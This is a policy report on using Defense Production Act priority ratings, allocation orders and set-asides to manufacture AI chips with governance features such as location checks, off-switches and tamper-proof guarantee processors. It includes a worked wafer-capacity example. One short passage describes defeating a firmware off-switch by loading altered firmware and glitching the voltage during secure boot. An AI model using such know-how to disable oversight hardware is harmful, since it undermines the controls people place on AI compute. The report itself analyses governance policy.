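# Defense Production Act priority ratings for manufacturing governance-equipped AI chips

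## What are governance-equipped AI chips, and why consider priority orders for them?

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a 1950 US law that lets the President prioritise, allocate and finance production for national defense. It allows the government to put a priority rating on an order, and the supplier must then schedule that order ahead of unrated ones if that is necessary to meet its delivery date. The Act has been briefly extended and is due to expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it.

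A governance-equipped chip is an AI chip with hardware or firmware that lets someone other than its owner verify or limit how the owner uses it. Researchers have proposed using such chips to catch smuggling, check that companies follow rules on training large AI models, and let rival states verify compliance with a treaty. The stronger designs have not yet been built. A government that wanted large numbers of these chips would also find that the factories making advanced AI chips have almost no capacity left to sell. A priority rating is one legal way to move its orders ahead of others.

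### From design to server

An AI accelerator, such as an Nvidia data-center GPU, is a chip package built to train or run AI models. It combines one or more large processor dies, which do the arithmetic, with several stacks of memory, and no single company makes the whole package.

A chip's designer, such as Nvidia, AMD, or a cloud company like Google or Amazon working for its own data centers, lays out the circuits and sends the layout to a factory. The designer also writes the chip's firmware, the low-level code that runs on the chip, and signs it with a secret key. Chips with secure boot won't run firmware that lacks this signature. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) concludes that firmware changes would therefore likely need substantial help from the designers.

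The layout then goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. The foundry prints the layout onto silicon wafers, each holding dozens of dies of this size. Taiwan's TSMC is the most important foundry for accelerators. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists TSMC, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States as the companies that dominated advanced logic production as of 2023, and all three depend on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. A foundry decides when to run each customer's wafers, within the limits of its contracts.

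High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies that sits beside the processor, is made separately. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Advanced packaging then joins the processor dies and the HBM into one accelerator. TSMC's main process for this, CoWoS, mounts them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC runs its own CoWoS lines, and outside packaging firms such as the American company Amkor do part of the work.

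Contract manufacturers finally mount the packages on boards and build the boards into servers. From then on, the buyer has physical control of the chip. The designer and the government then see little of what it does or where it goes, which governance features are meant to change.

### Three depths of change

Some proposed features report a chip's location. Others count the operations it performs, attest to which program it ran, or require a licence that someone must renew for the chip to keep working. For manufacturing, what a feature does matters less than how deeply it is built into the hardware. It can be firmware on security hardware that chips already have, a companion processor beside the chip, or new logic on the die.

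Some governance features can be added as firmware on security hardware that chips already have. Nvidia's H100, a GPU launched in 2022, has cryptographic keys fused in at manufacture, secure boot, and the ability to send an outside party signed evidence about its state. Firmware can build on these features to check a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means the chip is within about 150 kilometres of the server.

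Something close to this is now in commercial use on chips that Nvidia has already sold. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia told "neoclouds" (newer companies that mostly rent out GPUs) outside the United States that they must use its Fleet Intelligence tool to prove where their GPUs are, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (IANS, 2026) reports that the tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for Commerce Department audits. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs and uses server telemetry and signal delay.

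A proposed firmware off-switch would go further by stopping the chip unless its maker or a regulator periodically renewed its authorisation. The switch is vulnerable to anyone with physical access to the chip. In the common attack, as Petrie and Aarne describe it, the attacker loads altered firmware, then disturbs the voltage exactly when secure boot checks the signature, so that the check wrongly passes.

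**A companion processor.** The best-developed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. FlexHEG has two parts. The first is a "guarantee processor" that sits between the AI chip and the outside world, monitors the data and instructions passing in both directions, and can sign statements about them. Guarantee processors on many chips can pool their records, so a developer could prove that a training run stayed under a computation limit without revealing the model or how much computation it used. The second part is a sealed enclosure around both chips. If someone tries to open it, the device wipes its secret keys and, in the stricter version, blows microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.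 The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, for example by blocking the chip unless its owner installs a firmware update every three months.

FlexHEG is a proposal, and only parts of it have early prototypes. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements from outside the chip. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be.

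**New logic on the die.** Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would scatter thousands of small "security blocks" across the processor die, each in charge of some simple but essential function, such as routing data left or right. A block works like a prepaid meter:

1. At power-on its allowance is zero, and it generates a random number.
2. The chip's owner passes that number to whoever authorises use, who returns a licence valid for that number only.
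3. The block checks the signature on the licence and tops up its allowance.
4. Each operation uses up one unit, and at zero the block halts the function it controls.

An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them, whereas the firmware version has a single point to attack. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. No company is known to have built such a block. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale from deployable to speculative, and puts both on-chip metering and embedded off-switches in the class that still requires research and development.

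Only the companion processor and the on-die logic need new manufacturing, in different amounts. Petrie and Aarne consider several forms of guarantee processor, including a plug-in card and a replacement for the network card that connects an accelerator to the rest of the cluster. Either could go into servers with existing accelerators, so a government would be ordering a comparatively simple part. A guarantee processor inside the accelerator package would need new packaging runs, and on-die logic would need new wafers of the accelerator itself. These two versions would compete for the scarcest capacity.

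Whether governance features require new hardware depends on the adversary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumed that remote location checks would require newly made chips or an added processor, because a state that extracted a chip's private key could fake the chip's location. Fleet Intelligence uses neither, but it targets smugglers and careless cloud companies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which considers checks between states, warns that chips with inadequate security may need to be replaced entirely.

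Congress has so far targeted the easier adversary, someone who diverts exported chips. The Chip Security Act, one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the annual defense bill in November 2026, would require a way to detect diverted exports. The March 2026 committee text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), allows software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms, including periodic on-site audits, so companies could comply without new silicon. The Semiconductor Industry Association still called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia staff had privately told him that the company could track its chips (*Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, Newsroom America, 2026). Nvidia had not confirmed his account.

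The case for priority orders depends on the stronger governance features, which require new hardware. If firmware is good enough, there is nothing new to manufacture, so the DPA's priority powers would not help.

### Why a new chip has to wait or push

If a government does want new hardware, it will need manufacturing capacity that is already scarce. TSMC's two most advanced processes in volume production, 3nm and 2nm, and its CoWoS packaging were all in short supply late in the third quarter of 2026, with Nvidia and Apple taking the largest shares, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). The packaging lines have run full since 2024 and orders reach into 2027, according to a Chinese-language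 report on the financial site Wallstreetcn (赵, *量产与动工同月落地、十年长约锁定北美*).

TSMC is rapidly expanding its CoWoS chip packaging. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) cites market talk that output will reach at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027. But the packaging equipment alone takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, and customers are already dividing up the new capacity. Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of CoWoS to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall, according to *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026).

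A chip without reserved foundry capacity can be made only with unclaimed capacity or with capacity taken from another customer. Foundries often shift capacity between customers through negotiation, where large customers have the most to offer. For example, Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, recently gained 3nm capacity at TSMC after submitting more designs. A rated order would replace this negotiation with a legal duty to fill that order first, if the supplier is subject to the law. The resulting delay or loss of commercial production is called displacement.

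If Nvidia added governance logic to its own next generation of chips, it would make them in the production slots it already holds, so other customers would hardly be displaced. Priority orders become worth considering when the government wants the chips sooner than a designer would choose to make them, or wants them from a designer with no slots.

### Who has proposed using the Act

Very few people have proposed using priority orders for governance-equipped AI chips, and none have done so in detail. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) comes closest. It considers a scenario in which the US government has taken over the development of AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across all cognitive work) and asks how to make such a project safer. One of its recommendations is a verification programme in a Department of Energy laboratory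 to develop hardware mechanisms for checking compliance with treaties. It adds, in a single sentence, that the government could give Nvidia a defense contract for this work and use DPA powers to make the company prioritise it.

That contract would buy design work by Nvidia's engineers. Hastings-Woodhouse does not discuss wafers, packaging or TSMC, or say whose production would be displaced. A footnote in the paper addresses a separate question, whether the President could use the Act's wider powers over the distribution of goods to monopolise computing power for a government project. According to the footnote, a literal reading seems to allow this, but its feasibility is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

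Related proposals rely on other policy tools. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) calls for a major government programme on on-chip security, built on export controls and the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for compute limits in hardware together with quotas on chip production. The quotas would hold output down, which is close to the opposite of what a priority order would do.

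The Act has been used in AI policy once before. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, relied on the DPA to make developers of large models report to the government. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) relays the objection that this use was improper because Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies for defense, not to restrict access to them. An order for chips is a purchase, which is what the Act's priority powers are for, but the objection could still apply because these chips are meant to restrict access.

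### An example order

No published proposal gives quantities, so the rest of this report uses the example of an order for 100,000 governance-equipped accelerators, delivered over six months. Fleet Intelligence already covers roughly that many GPUs. The example's inputs are assumptions, chosen to be plausible for a large current design; no company has published them for a real product of this kind.

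| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 100,000 over six months | Assumption |
| Large processor dies in each | 2 | Assumption |
| Candidate dies per wafer | 60 | Assumption |
| Share of dies that are usable | 70% | Assumption |
| Usable dies per wafer | 42 | 60 × 0.70 |
| Accelerators per wafer | 21 | 42 ÷ 2 |
| Wafers in total | about 4,800 | 100,000 ÷ 21 |
| Wafers per month | about 800 | 4,800 ÷ 6 |

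The usable share is the least certain input, because foundries and designers keep it secret. At 50% the order would need about 1,100 wafers a month, and at 90% about 620. Leaving out packaging losses changes the total by only about 2%, because CoWoS yields exceed 98%, according to the headline of Chen (2026), *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*. The governance logic also has little effect on the total, if Petrie's estimate that it takes up 0.5% of the die is right. The table counts only processor wafers, but the order would also need HBM and space on the packaging lines.

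The securities firm Mizuho forecasts that TSMC will have CoWoS capacity of 140,000 wafers a month in 2026, according to the Chinese-language TechNews article *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026). Fewer than 21 finished accelerators fit on each of these packaging wafers, since each package has to hold the memory as well as the two dies. The order would therefore take somewhat more than 800 packaging wafers a month, probably about 1% of TSMC's total. Even that small share would have to come out of another customer's allocation, because the lines are full.

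## How do priority ratings and allocation orders work?

Section 101 of the Defense Production Act gives the US government two ways to make room for the example order on production lines that are already full. It can put a priority rating on the order, or it can issue an allocation order, which controls how a supplier divides up its materials or capacity. The government can issue an allocation order before anybody has ordered a chip.

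### From the Act to a purchase order

Under section 101(a), codified in *Priority in contracts and orders*, the President can require companies to perform contracts he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" before any others. He can also require any company he finds capable of the work, such as a foundry, to accept these contracts. Employment contracts are exempt, so he can't compel anyone to work at the foundry. The same subsection lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" to whatever extent he thinks the national defense needs.

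Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in 2012, delegates these powers to six departments, each responsible for certain resources. Agriculture handles food, for example, and Health and Human Services handles medical supplies. Commerce handles everything the order does not assign to another department, including chips. A department may normally use the powers only to support a programme that the Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security has determined in writing to be necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense.

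In September 2026, President Trump let the Interior and Energy departments each use some of the Act's energy powers independently, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026). Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026) reported that Interior set its own procedures for rated energy orders in December. Both changes concern energy, so Commerce still has authority over chips.

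Commerce applies its share of the powers through a regulation, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS) (Part 700 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers US export controls on chips, runs the system. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) amended the regulation in a rule that took effect on 21 August 2024. The rule reworded definitions and updated the list of eligible programmes, but left the procedures for placing, accepting and filling rated orders unchanged.

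For the example order to carry a rating all the way to the factory, four things would have to happen:

1. The Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security determines in writing that the chip programme promotes the national defense.
2. Commerce authorises an agency to use ratings for that programme.
3. The agency puts the rating on its contract with the chip's designer.
4. The designer puts the same rating on its own orders for wafers, memory and packaging.

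Commerce has given five agencies standing authority to place ratings: the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, and the General Services Administration, which buys supplies for the rest of the government. Each can use ratings for the programmes that Schedule I assigns to it. Commerce can also authorise other agencies, companies and foreign governments case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System Program (DPAS)*. The bureau's FAQ, *Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)*, explains that nobody can self-assign the authority, and that a programme that appears to match an entry on Schedule I still needs the written determination and Commerce's written authorisation.

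None of this requires an emergency. The Department of Defense rates about 400,000 contracts a year, and its contractors place roughly 400,000 more rated orders with their suppliers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's training slides, *Introduction to the Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2024). The example order would be unusual in its target, a production line that mostly serves cloud companies.

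If Congress lets the Act lapse on 11 December, Commerce would keep only a narrower authority over priorities. The regulation, in the copy on the trade-information site CustomsMobile, also draws on the Selective Service Act and related statutes. A 1991 executive order gives Commerce authority over priorities under those laws, but not the power to allocate. The laws mainly concern military purchases, so a civilian agency buying chips to verify a treaty could not count on them.

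### What a rated order contains, and how fast a supplier must answer

A rated order is an ordinary purchase order with four additions:

- **A priority rating.** This combines a level, DO or DX, with a symbol for the programme. A7 is the symbol for defense electronics, so if the Pentagon bought the example's accelerators under that heading, the rating would be DO-A7. The programme symbol has no effect on priority.
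- **A delivery date.** "Immediately" and "as soon as possible" don't count.
- **A signature** from someone with authority to sign rated orders.
- **A statement** that this is a rated order for national defense use and that the supplier must follow the DPAS regulation.

A supplier must treat an order that lacks any of these as unrated. Even if an agency has Commerce's letter of authorisation, its order is unrated until it puts the rating on the contract.

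The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing, and 10 for a DX order. The buyer can demand an answer in as little as six hours if the order responds to a disaster that has already happened, or 12 hours if the disaster is imminent. A programme to make chips over six months would presumably follow the ordinary deadlines.

With a few exceptions, the supplier must accept a rated order, even if it has never dealt with the buyer or unrated orders already fill its schedule. It can't charge more than it would for a comparable unrated order, though the bureau allows it to pass on extra costs it incurs to meet the delivery date.

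The rules also forbid a supplier to accept a delivery date it can't meet. It must instead offer to accept the order for the earliest date it can meet. Nor can it accept conditionally, such as by saying "yes, if we can get the memory". The designer may have to answer the agency before it hears from the foundry, because it has 15 working days to reply to the agency and the foundry has 15 working days to reply to the designer. The bureau advises a company that can't yet tell when it can deliver to give its best estimate and correct it later.

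An agency can also add a rating to an order already in the queue. Under the federal regulations (eCFR, *Changes or cancellations of priority ratings and rated orders*), the preference then runs from the day the supplier receives the change, not from the date of the original order. Small design changes before production starts don't turn a rated order into a new one, but a change that significantly alters the supplier's schedule does, and the supplier must then accept or reject the order again. This is a risk for on-die governance features, which an agency might well want to revise.

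### DO and DX

DX orders take priority over DO orders, and both take priority over unrated orders. Orders with the same rating rank equally. There is no rating between DO and DX, so there is no way to mark one DO programme as more important than another.

DO is the normal level. The Department of Defense (2022) puts it on "the vast majority" of its contracts and reserves DX for a short list of programmes. The Navy's purchasing rules, *Priorities and Allocations*, name several of them: the Trident missile and the submarines that carry it, ballistic missile defense, the presidential helicopters, and the E-6B aircraft that relay commands to nuclear forces.

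According to the Pentagon's 2022 list, only the Secretary of Defense can approve a DX rating, while the 2024 training slides add the Deputy Secretary. According to the slides, those two officials approve every DX rating now in use. A Department of Energy programme for governance-equipped chips could use DO ratings under the department's own delegation. Under current practice, though, it could use DX only if the Pentagon's leadership agreed to rank the chips alongside nuclear submarines.

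### When other work has to move

The scheduling rule requires a supplier to change its schedule only when it can't otherwise meet the rated order's delivery date. CustomsMobile's *Preferential scheduling* reproduces the rule as it stood in February 2026. If a foundry has enough slack to deliver the rated order on time, every other customer keeps its place in the queue.

In the regulation's example, a company holds a DO order due on 3 June and receives a DX order due on 15 July. If it can meet both dates, it keeps its schedule and ships the lower-rated DO order first. If it can't, the DX order takes precedence.

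The amount of commercial production that a rated order displaces therefore depends heavily on its delivery date, not only on its rating. An agency that needs 100,000 accelerators in six months displaces about twice as much commercial production each month as one that can wait a year. The agency can't pick an early date just to be safe, because the rules bar anyone from using a rated order to get goods sooner or in greater quantity than needed.

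If a rated order's delivery date requires it, a supplier must divert goods that it is already processing or that are ready for delivery to someone else. A foundry can't turn a half-finished wafer into a different chip, because the wafer already carries another customer's circuits, but it can divert machine time, blank wafers and chemicals. Finished parts are easier to divert. For example, a packaging plant holding suitable HBM for a commercial customer could use it for the rated order.

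A rated order affects only orders that compete for the same equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a factory whose two lines make different products and can't substitute for each other. A rated order for a product from line A doesn't change the schedule of line B. A foundry that received the example order would reschedule its leading-node line but not its older processes. The order would also displace customers in the separate queue for packaging.

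### Passing the rating to suppliers

A designer can't fill the example order by itself because it owns no factory. The regulation requires every company that receives a rated order to place rated orders for whatever it needs to fill that order, with the same rating and all four parts. In the regulation's own example, a company with a DO-A3 order for a ship's navigation system must put DO-A3 on its order for the semiconductors inside. The requirement passes from supplier to supplier within the United States, but the rating has no legal force abroad.

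In the example, the agency would place one order with the designer, and the designer would place at least three, for wafers, HBM and packaging. Each order needs its own delivery date, which the designer has to set by working backwards from the agency's. If packaging takes two months, the wafers must be due at least two months before the finished accelerators. A foundry looks only at the date on its own order, so a designer that sets the wafer date too late could lose much of the benefit of the rating, even if everyone follows the rules.

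Several details of the regulation matter for chips:

- The rating covers material that becomes scrap. All 4,800 wafers in the example would qualify, including the 30% of dies that the example assumes are faulty.
- The rating also covers maintenance parts and operating supplies, such as chemicals, under a separate symbol (H7).
- It does not cover new production equipment or plant expansion without specific permission. A foundry couldn't use the example order's rating to jump the queue for another lithography machine.
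- A designer may put rated and unrated wafers on the same purchase order, but must mark them separately. If it orders 5,000 wafers a month and 800 of them are rated, the foundry gives preference to the 800.
- A company that can't buy a part in time must use its own stock. It may then replace the stock with a rated order within 90 days, but only at DO level, even if the original order was DX.

The rule about stock could matter a good deal for HBM. If new stacks would arrive too late for the government's chips, a designer would have to use memory it had set aside for its commercial accelerators. It could then replace that memory under a DO rating, which would shift the shortage to other memory buyers.

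A company also does not have to rate an order below $125,000 or half of the federal threshold for simplified purchasing, whichever is higher, as long as it can get delivery on time without the rating. Wafer orders would be far above this limit, but the exception spares the designer some paperwork on minor parts.

### When something goes wrong

Once an agency has the authority to place ratings, Commerce generally gets involved only if there is a problem. Anyone in the chain can then request special priorities assistance, which means asking the government to step in. eCFR's *Special Priorities Assistance* requires that the need for the item be urgent and that the applicant have already made a reasonable effort to solve the problem. Officials can help find a supplier, make sure a supplier honours the rating, or settle a conflict between rated orders.

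Commerce can also use this process to extend a rating to things it would not normally cover, such as production equipment, plant expansion, and computers that are not components of a product, which are the regulation's examples. An applicant can ask for a rating before the main contract exists. Commerce then considers how likely the contract is, how the orders would affect suppliers and other programmes, whether there is only one source, and whether the item has a long lead time. Advanced chips have long lead times, which would help an application. But the applicant takes the financial risk, because if the government never signs the contract, it owes nothing for the orders that the applicant has to cancel.

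Officials may refuse help to someone who wants a lower price or a competitive advantage. They may also refuse someone who seeks an unwarranted share of scarce goods by disrupting an industry's own system for distributing them. A foundry already rationing its capacity among customers might raise this second objection against a designer, but would find it harder to raise against an agency with a real deadline.

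If persuasion fails, Commerce can issue a directive, an official instruction to deliver a particular item or take some other action by a set time. A directive outranks even DX orders unless it provides otherwise. A foundry under a directive can't use it to compel its own suppliers unless the directive expressly allows that.

Wilful violation is a crime, with a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both, according to Bureau of Industry and Security training slides. On an order for 100,000 accelerators, a single maximum fine is ten cents per chip. The fine alone would not deter a foundry from protecting its best customer, but the threat of prison might have more effect on the managers who would have to sign the refusal.

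A company that thinks an order is unreasonable can also ask Commerce for an adjustment or exception. Commerce must answer within 25 working days, and the company can appeal within 45 days of a denial.

### The example order on a full line

Suppose a US foundry has a leading-node line that makes 10,000 wafers a month, all already sold. The designer of the governance-equipped chip places a rated order for 4,800 wafers, with 800 due each month for six months. Assume the earlier orders continue at the same rate and any slot on the line can be used for the new chip. The result depends on the orders already in the queue.

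| Already in the line each month | New order rated DO | New order rated DX |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 unrated | 800 unrated wafers move; order takes 6 months | Same as DO |
| 1,000 DO and 9,000 unrated | 800 unrated wafers move; order takes 6 months | Same as DO |
| 9,500 DO and 500 unrated | 500 unrated wafers move; order takes 9.6 months | 500 unrated and 300 DO wafers move; order takes 6 months |
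| 9,500 DX and 500 unrated | 500 unrated wafers move; order takes 9.6 months | Same as DO |

When the whole line is commercial, a DO or DX rating takes the same 800 wafers a month, or 8% of the line, from unrated orders. The only difference is that a DX order gets a reply five working days sooner. In practice the line is probably close to fully commercial, since cloud companies and phone makers buy most of the world's leading-node wafers. An agency would therefore gain little from the political effort of seeking a DX rating.

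The regulation doesn't specify which unrated customers must give way. If the foundry delays them all equally, the 4,800 wafers amount to 0.48 of a month's output, so every other customer is about two weeks behind by the end of the six months. The foundry could instead take all the wafers from a single customer that buys 800 a month, which would then get nothing for half a year. The foundry has a strong incentive to protect its largest accounts, so the burden could easily fall on smaller chip companies.

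An earlier rated order doesn't delay a new one as long as there is enough unrated work to displace. In the table's second row, a military contractor already has 1,000 DO wafers a month and keeps all of them. A new order is delayed when existing rated orders nearly fill the line. With 9,500 DO wafers a month already accepted, a new DO order can claim only the 500 unrated ones. The foundry must reject the dates the designer asked for and offer the earliest it can meet. At 500 wafers a month, the order takes 4,800 ÷ 500 = 9.6 months.

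A DX rating is valuable in this situation. The foundry would still displace the 500 unrated wafers first, because DO orders outrank them, and would then take the remaining 300 from the DO orders. But if the 9,500 wafers are also DX-rated, a new DX order can't displace them and has to wait unless Commerce issues a directive putting it ahead.

The rule changes slightly once the foundry has accepted two orders of equal rank. Suppose it has accepted the new DO order for 500 wafers a month alongside the older one for 9,500, and then a broken machine cuts output to 9,700, leaving it 300 short. The foundry must serve whichever delivery is due first, even if that order is newer. If the dates are the same, the order it received first takes precedence. A supplier or customer who can't accept the outcome can ask for special priorities assistance.

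### Allocation orders

A rating applies to a purchase, so it needs a buyer, a product and a delivery date. Commerce can use its allocation power without any of these to decide in advance how much of a material or a factory's capacity will go to a given purpose. Other agencies can place ratings, but only Commerce can issue allocation orders for industrial goods.

Allocation orders are subject to stricter conditions than priority ratings. Under eCFR's *Allocation Actions*, as in force in July 2026, Commerce may allocate only when ratings can't secure enough supply for national defense, or when using ratings would cause "a severe and prolonged disruption" to the supplies that normal US economic activity depends on. It may not ration goods at the retail level. It must spread the burden fairly among suppliers and can't make any of them give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market.

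Before issuing an allocation order, Commerce must write a plan that includes the written determination that the programme promotes the national defense, the circumstances that make allocation necessary, the goods and suppliers involved, and the percentage of output that will go to each purpose. The plan must also set start and end dates and evaluate the effect on the civilian market. Commerce can send the order to named companies, or bind a whole class of companies by publishing it in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal. A company that can't comply fully must explain why and comply as far as it can.

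Section 101(b) of the Act also bars the government from using priority ratings or allocations "to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" unless the President makes two findings. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. The second is that defense needs can't otherwise be met without dislocating the normal civilian market so badly "as to create appreciable hardship". Congress put this restriction into roughly its present form in 1953, when it ended most of the Korean War controls on civilian goods.

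Under the executive order and the regulation, the Secretary of Commerce makes the findings in writing and sends them to the President through the national security and homeland security advisers. The President must approve them before Commerce acts. The statute doesn't require much detail. In March 2020, President Trump made the findings for medical supplies in one sentence of an executive order, which named protective equipment and ventilators as examples.

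An order that reserved 8% of one line probably wouldn't need these findings. The foundry could still sell the other 92% to anyone, so the government would hardly be controlling the general distribution of accelerators. The findings may also be unnecessary because Section 101(b) restricts control over a "material", while the allocation power also covers "facilities", and time on a production line looks more like a facility. That argument is open to challenge, because Executive Order 13603 treats the restriction as covering related services, and a foundry sells a service.

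An order dividing all American-made accelerators between the government and the cloud companies would clearly fall under section 101(b). Using the Act to monopolise computing power for a government AI project, an idea Hastings-Woodhouse raises in a footnote, would too. The President could easily meet the scarcity test because supplies are so tight. The hardship test becomes easier to meet as the government's demand grows, so it would be harder to meet for a small programme. Taking 8% of one line would inconvenience some customers, but it is difficult to describe that as a significant dislocation of the market.

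**The three forms.** An allocation order can be a set-aside, a directive or an allotment.

| Form | What it does | How it might apply to AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Set-aside | Makes a company reserve materials, services or capacity for rated orders that it has not yet received | A foundry keeps 800 wafer slots a month free for governance-equipped chips |
| Directive | Makes a company take or stop some action, such as cutting production of an item or diverting materials to another use | A memory maker shifts part of its output to HBM |
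| Allotment | Sets the maximum quantity of something that may go to a specific defense use | A chip programme may draw up to a fixed number of HBM stacks |

### What a set-aside would add

Suppose Commerce orders the same foundry to set aside 8% of its line from 1 March, while engineers are still finishing the governance-equipped design. No agency could place a useful rated order on that date, because there is no finished layout to print and nobody can promise a delivery date. Without the set-aside, the foundry would sell all 10,000 wafers and have to take 800 back from its customers when the rated order arrived, perhaps with only a few weeks' warning. Under the set-aside, those customers know from March that only 9,200 wafers are available to them.

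The reserved slots also aren't tied to one designer, so if two companies were developing governance-equipped chips, whichever finished first could use the slots. A priority rating doesn't allow this because it applies to a particular order.

A set-aside could also protect the programme from other government buyers. Commerce must explain in each allocation order how it relates to DX, DO and unrated orders, whether already accepted or still to come. It could therefore bar later DO orders from using the reserved 800 wafers. In the table's third row, the new order took 9.6 months because earlier DO work had filled 95% of the line. A set-aside in place before that work arrived would have kept enough capacity free to finish the order in six months.

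A set-aside can waste capacity because it takes effect on a date that officials choose in advance. A rating, by contrast, displaces commercial wafers only when the government's own wafers are ready to replace them. If the design isn't ready until 1 June, three months of reserved capacity, or 2,400 wafers, would go unused. That is enough for about 50,000 accelerators at the example's rate of 21 per wafer. Commerce could avoid most of this loss by letting the foundry sell the slots until the design is ready, or by starting the set-aside later. New chip designs often run late, so relying on the date alone would be unwise.

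Commerce would also have trouble justifying a set-aside for an order of this size. The regulation allows allocation only where ratings would fail or would badly disrupt the economy, and a DO rating could get 800 wafers a month from a mostly commercial line without that disruption. Unless no competitor could make the chip, the fairness rule is also a problem, because the set-aside would take capacity from one foundry and none from its competitors. The case for a set-aside would be much stronger if rated military work already filled the line, or if the government wanted several million accelerators instead of 100,000.

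## Would governance-equipped chips qualify for a rating, and could a supplier refuse the order?

An order can carry a priority rating only if it supports a national defense programme. Chips can qualify, since the regulation uses semiconductors as an example of a rated purchase, but the agency must justify what it wants them for. Even then, a supplier can refuse on a few grounds. One is that it doesn't supply the item, which is a serious obstacle to ordering a chip that nobody has built yet.

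### What counts as national defense

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) gives the current definition of national defense. It covers programmes for military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling and space, military or critical infrastructure assistance to "any foreign nation", and "any directly related activity". It also includes emergency preparedness and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. The definition doesn't list AI, computing or arms control, so governance-equipped chips have to qualify under one of the headings above.

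Chips for the military's own computers qualify easily, but chips for checking whether companies obey a civilian rule on AI training are much harder to place. They probably fit best under critical infrastructure, which the Act defines as physical or cyber-based systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, including economic security. The largest AI data centers plausibly meet that definition, and a chip in a tamper-proof enclosure that stops a thief from copying a model would help protect them. A chip that only counts operations for an inspector does little to protect a data center, so an agency would have a stronger case for one that also prevented model theft.

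A treaty would also need chips in other countries. The words "any foreign nation" aren't limited to allies, so read literally, they could allow a rated order to supply a rival that had signed the treaty. It is debatable whether giving a rival chips that let Americans check its data centers counts as "assistance."

Presidents have read the Act's definition of "national defense" broadly. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains of an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" under both parties. Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, makes a related point about wind and solar power. In July 2026 the President made a determination under section 101 that led Commerce to restrict exports of tungsten and of black mass, the shredded material left from recycled batteries.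 According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), Commerce skipped the usual public comment period and put the rule into effect immediately.

A president who wanted governance-equipped chips would therefore have plenty of precedent for reading the Act broadly. Opponents could still object, as critics of President Biden's AI reporting rule did, that the Act is for securing supplies and not for restricting access, though that objection is weakest when the government is buying the chips for itself.

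### Three possible buyers

Each of the three secretaries who can make the written determination covers a separate field. The Secretary of Defense covers military production, space, military aid to other countries and the Pentagon's stockpiles. The Secretary of Energy covers the production, distribution and use of energy. The Secretary of Homeland Security covers all other national defense programmes. Schedule I, the regulation's list of approved programmes, gives each programme its symbol and names the agency that may use it.

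| | Pentagon | Civilian verification agency | Private data-center operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the determination | Secretary of Defense | Probably Homeland Security | Depends on the programme; probably Homeland Security |
| Likely entry on Schedule I | A7, electronic and communications equipment | N7, critical infrastructure protection | N7, or H8, "designated programs" |
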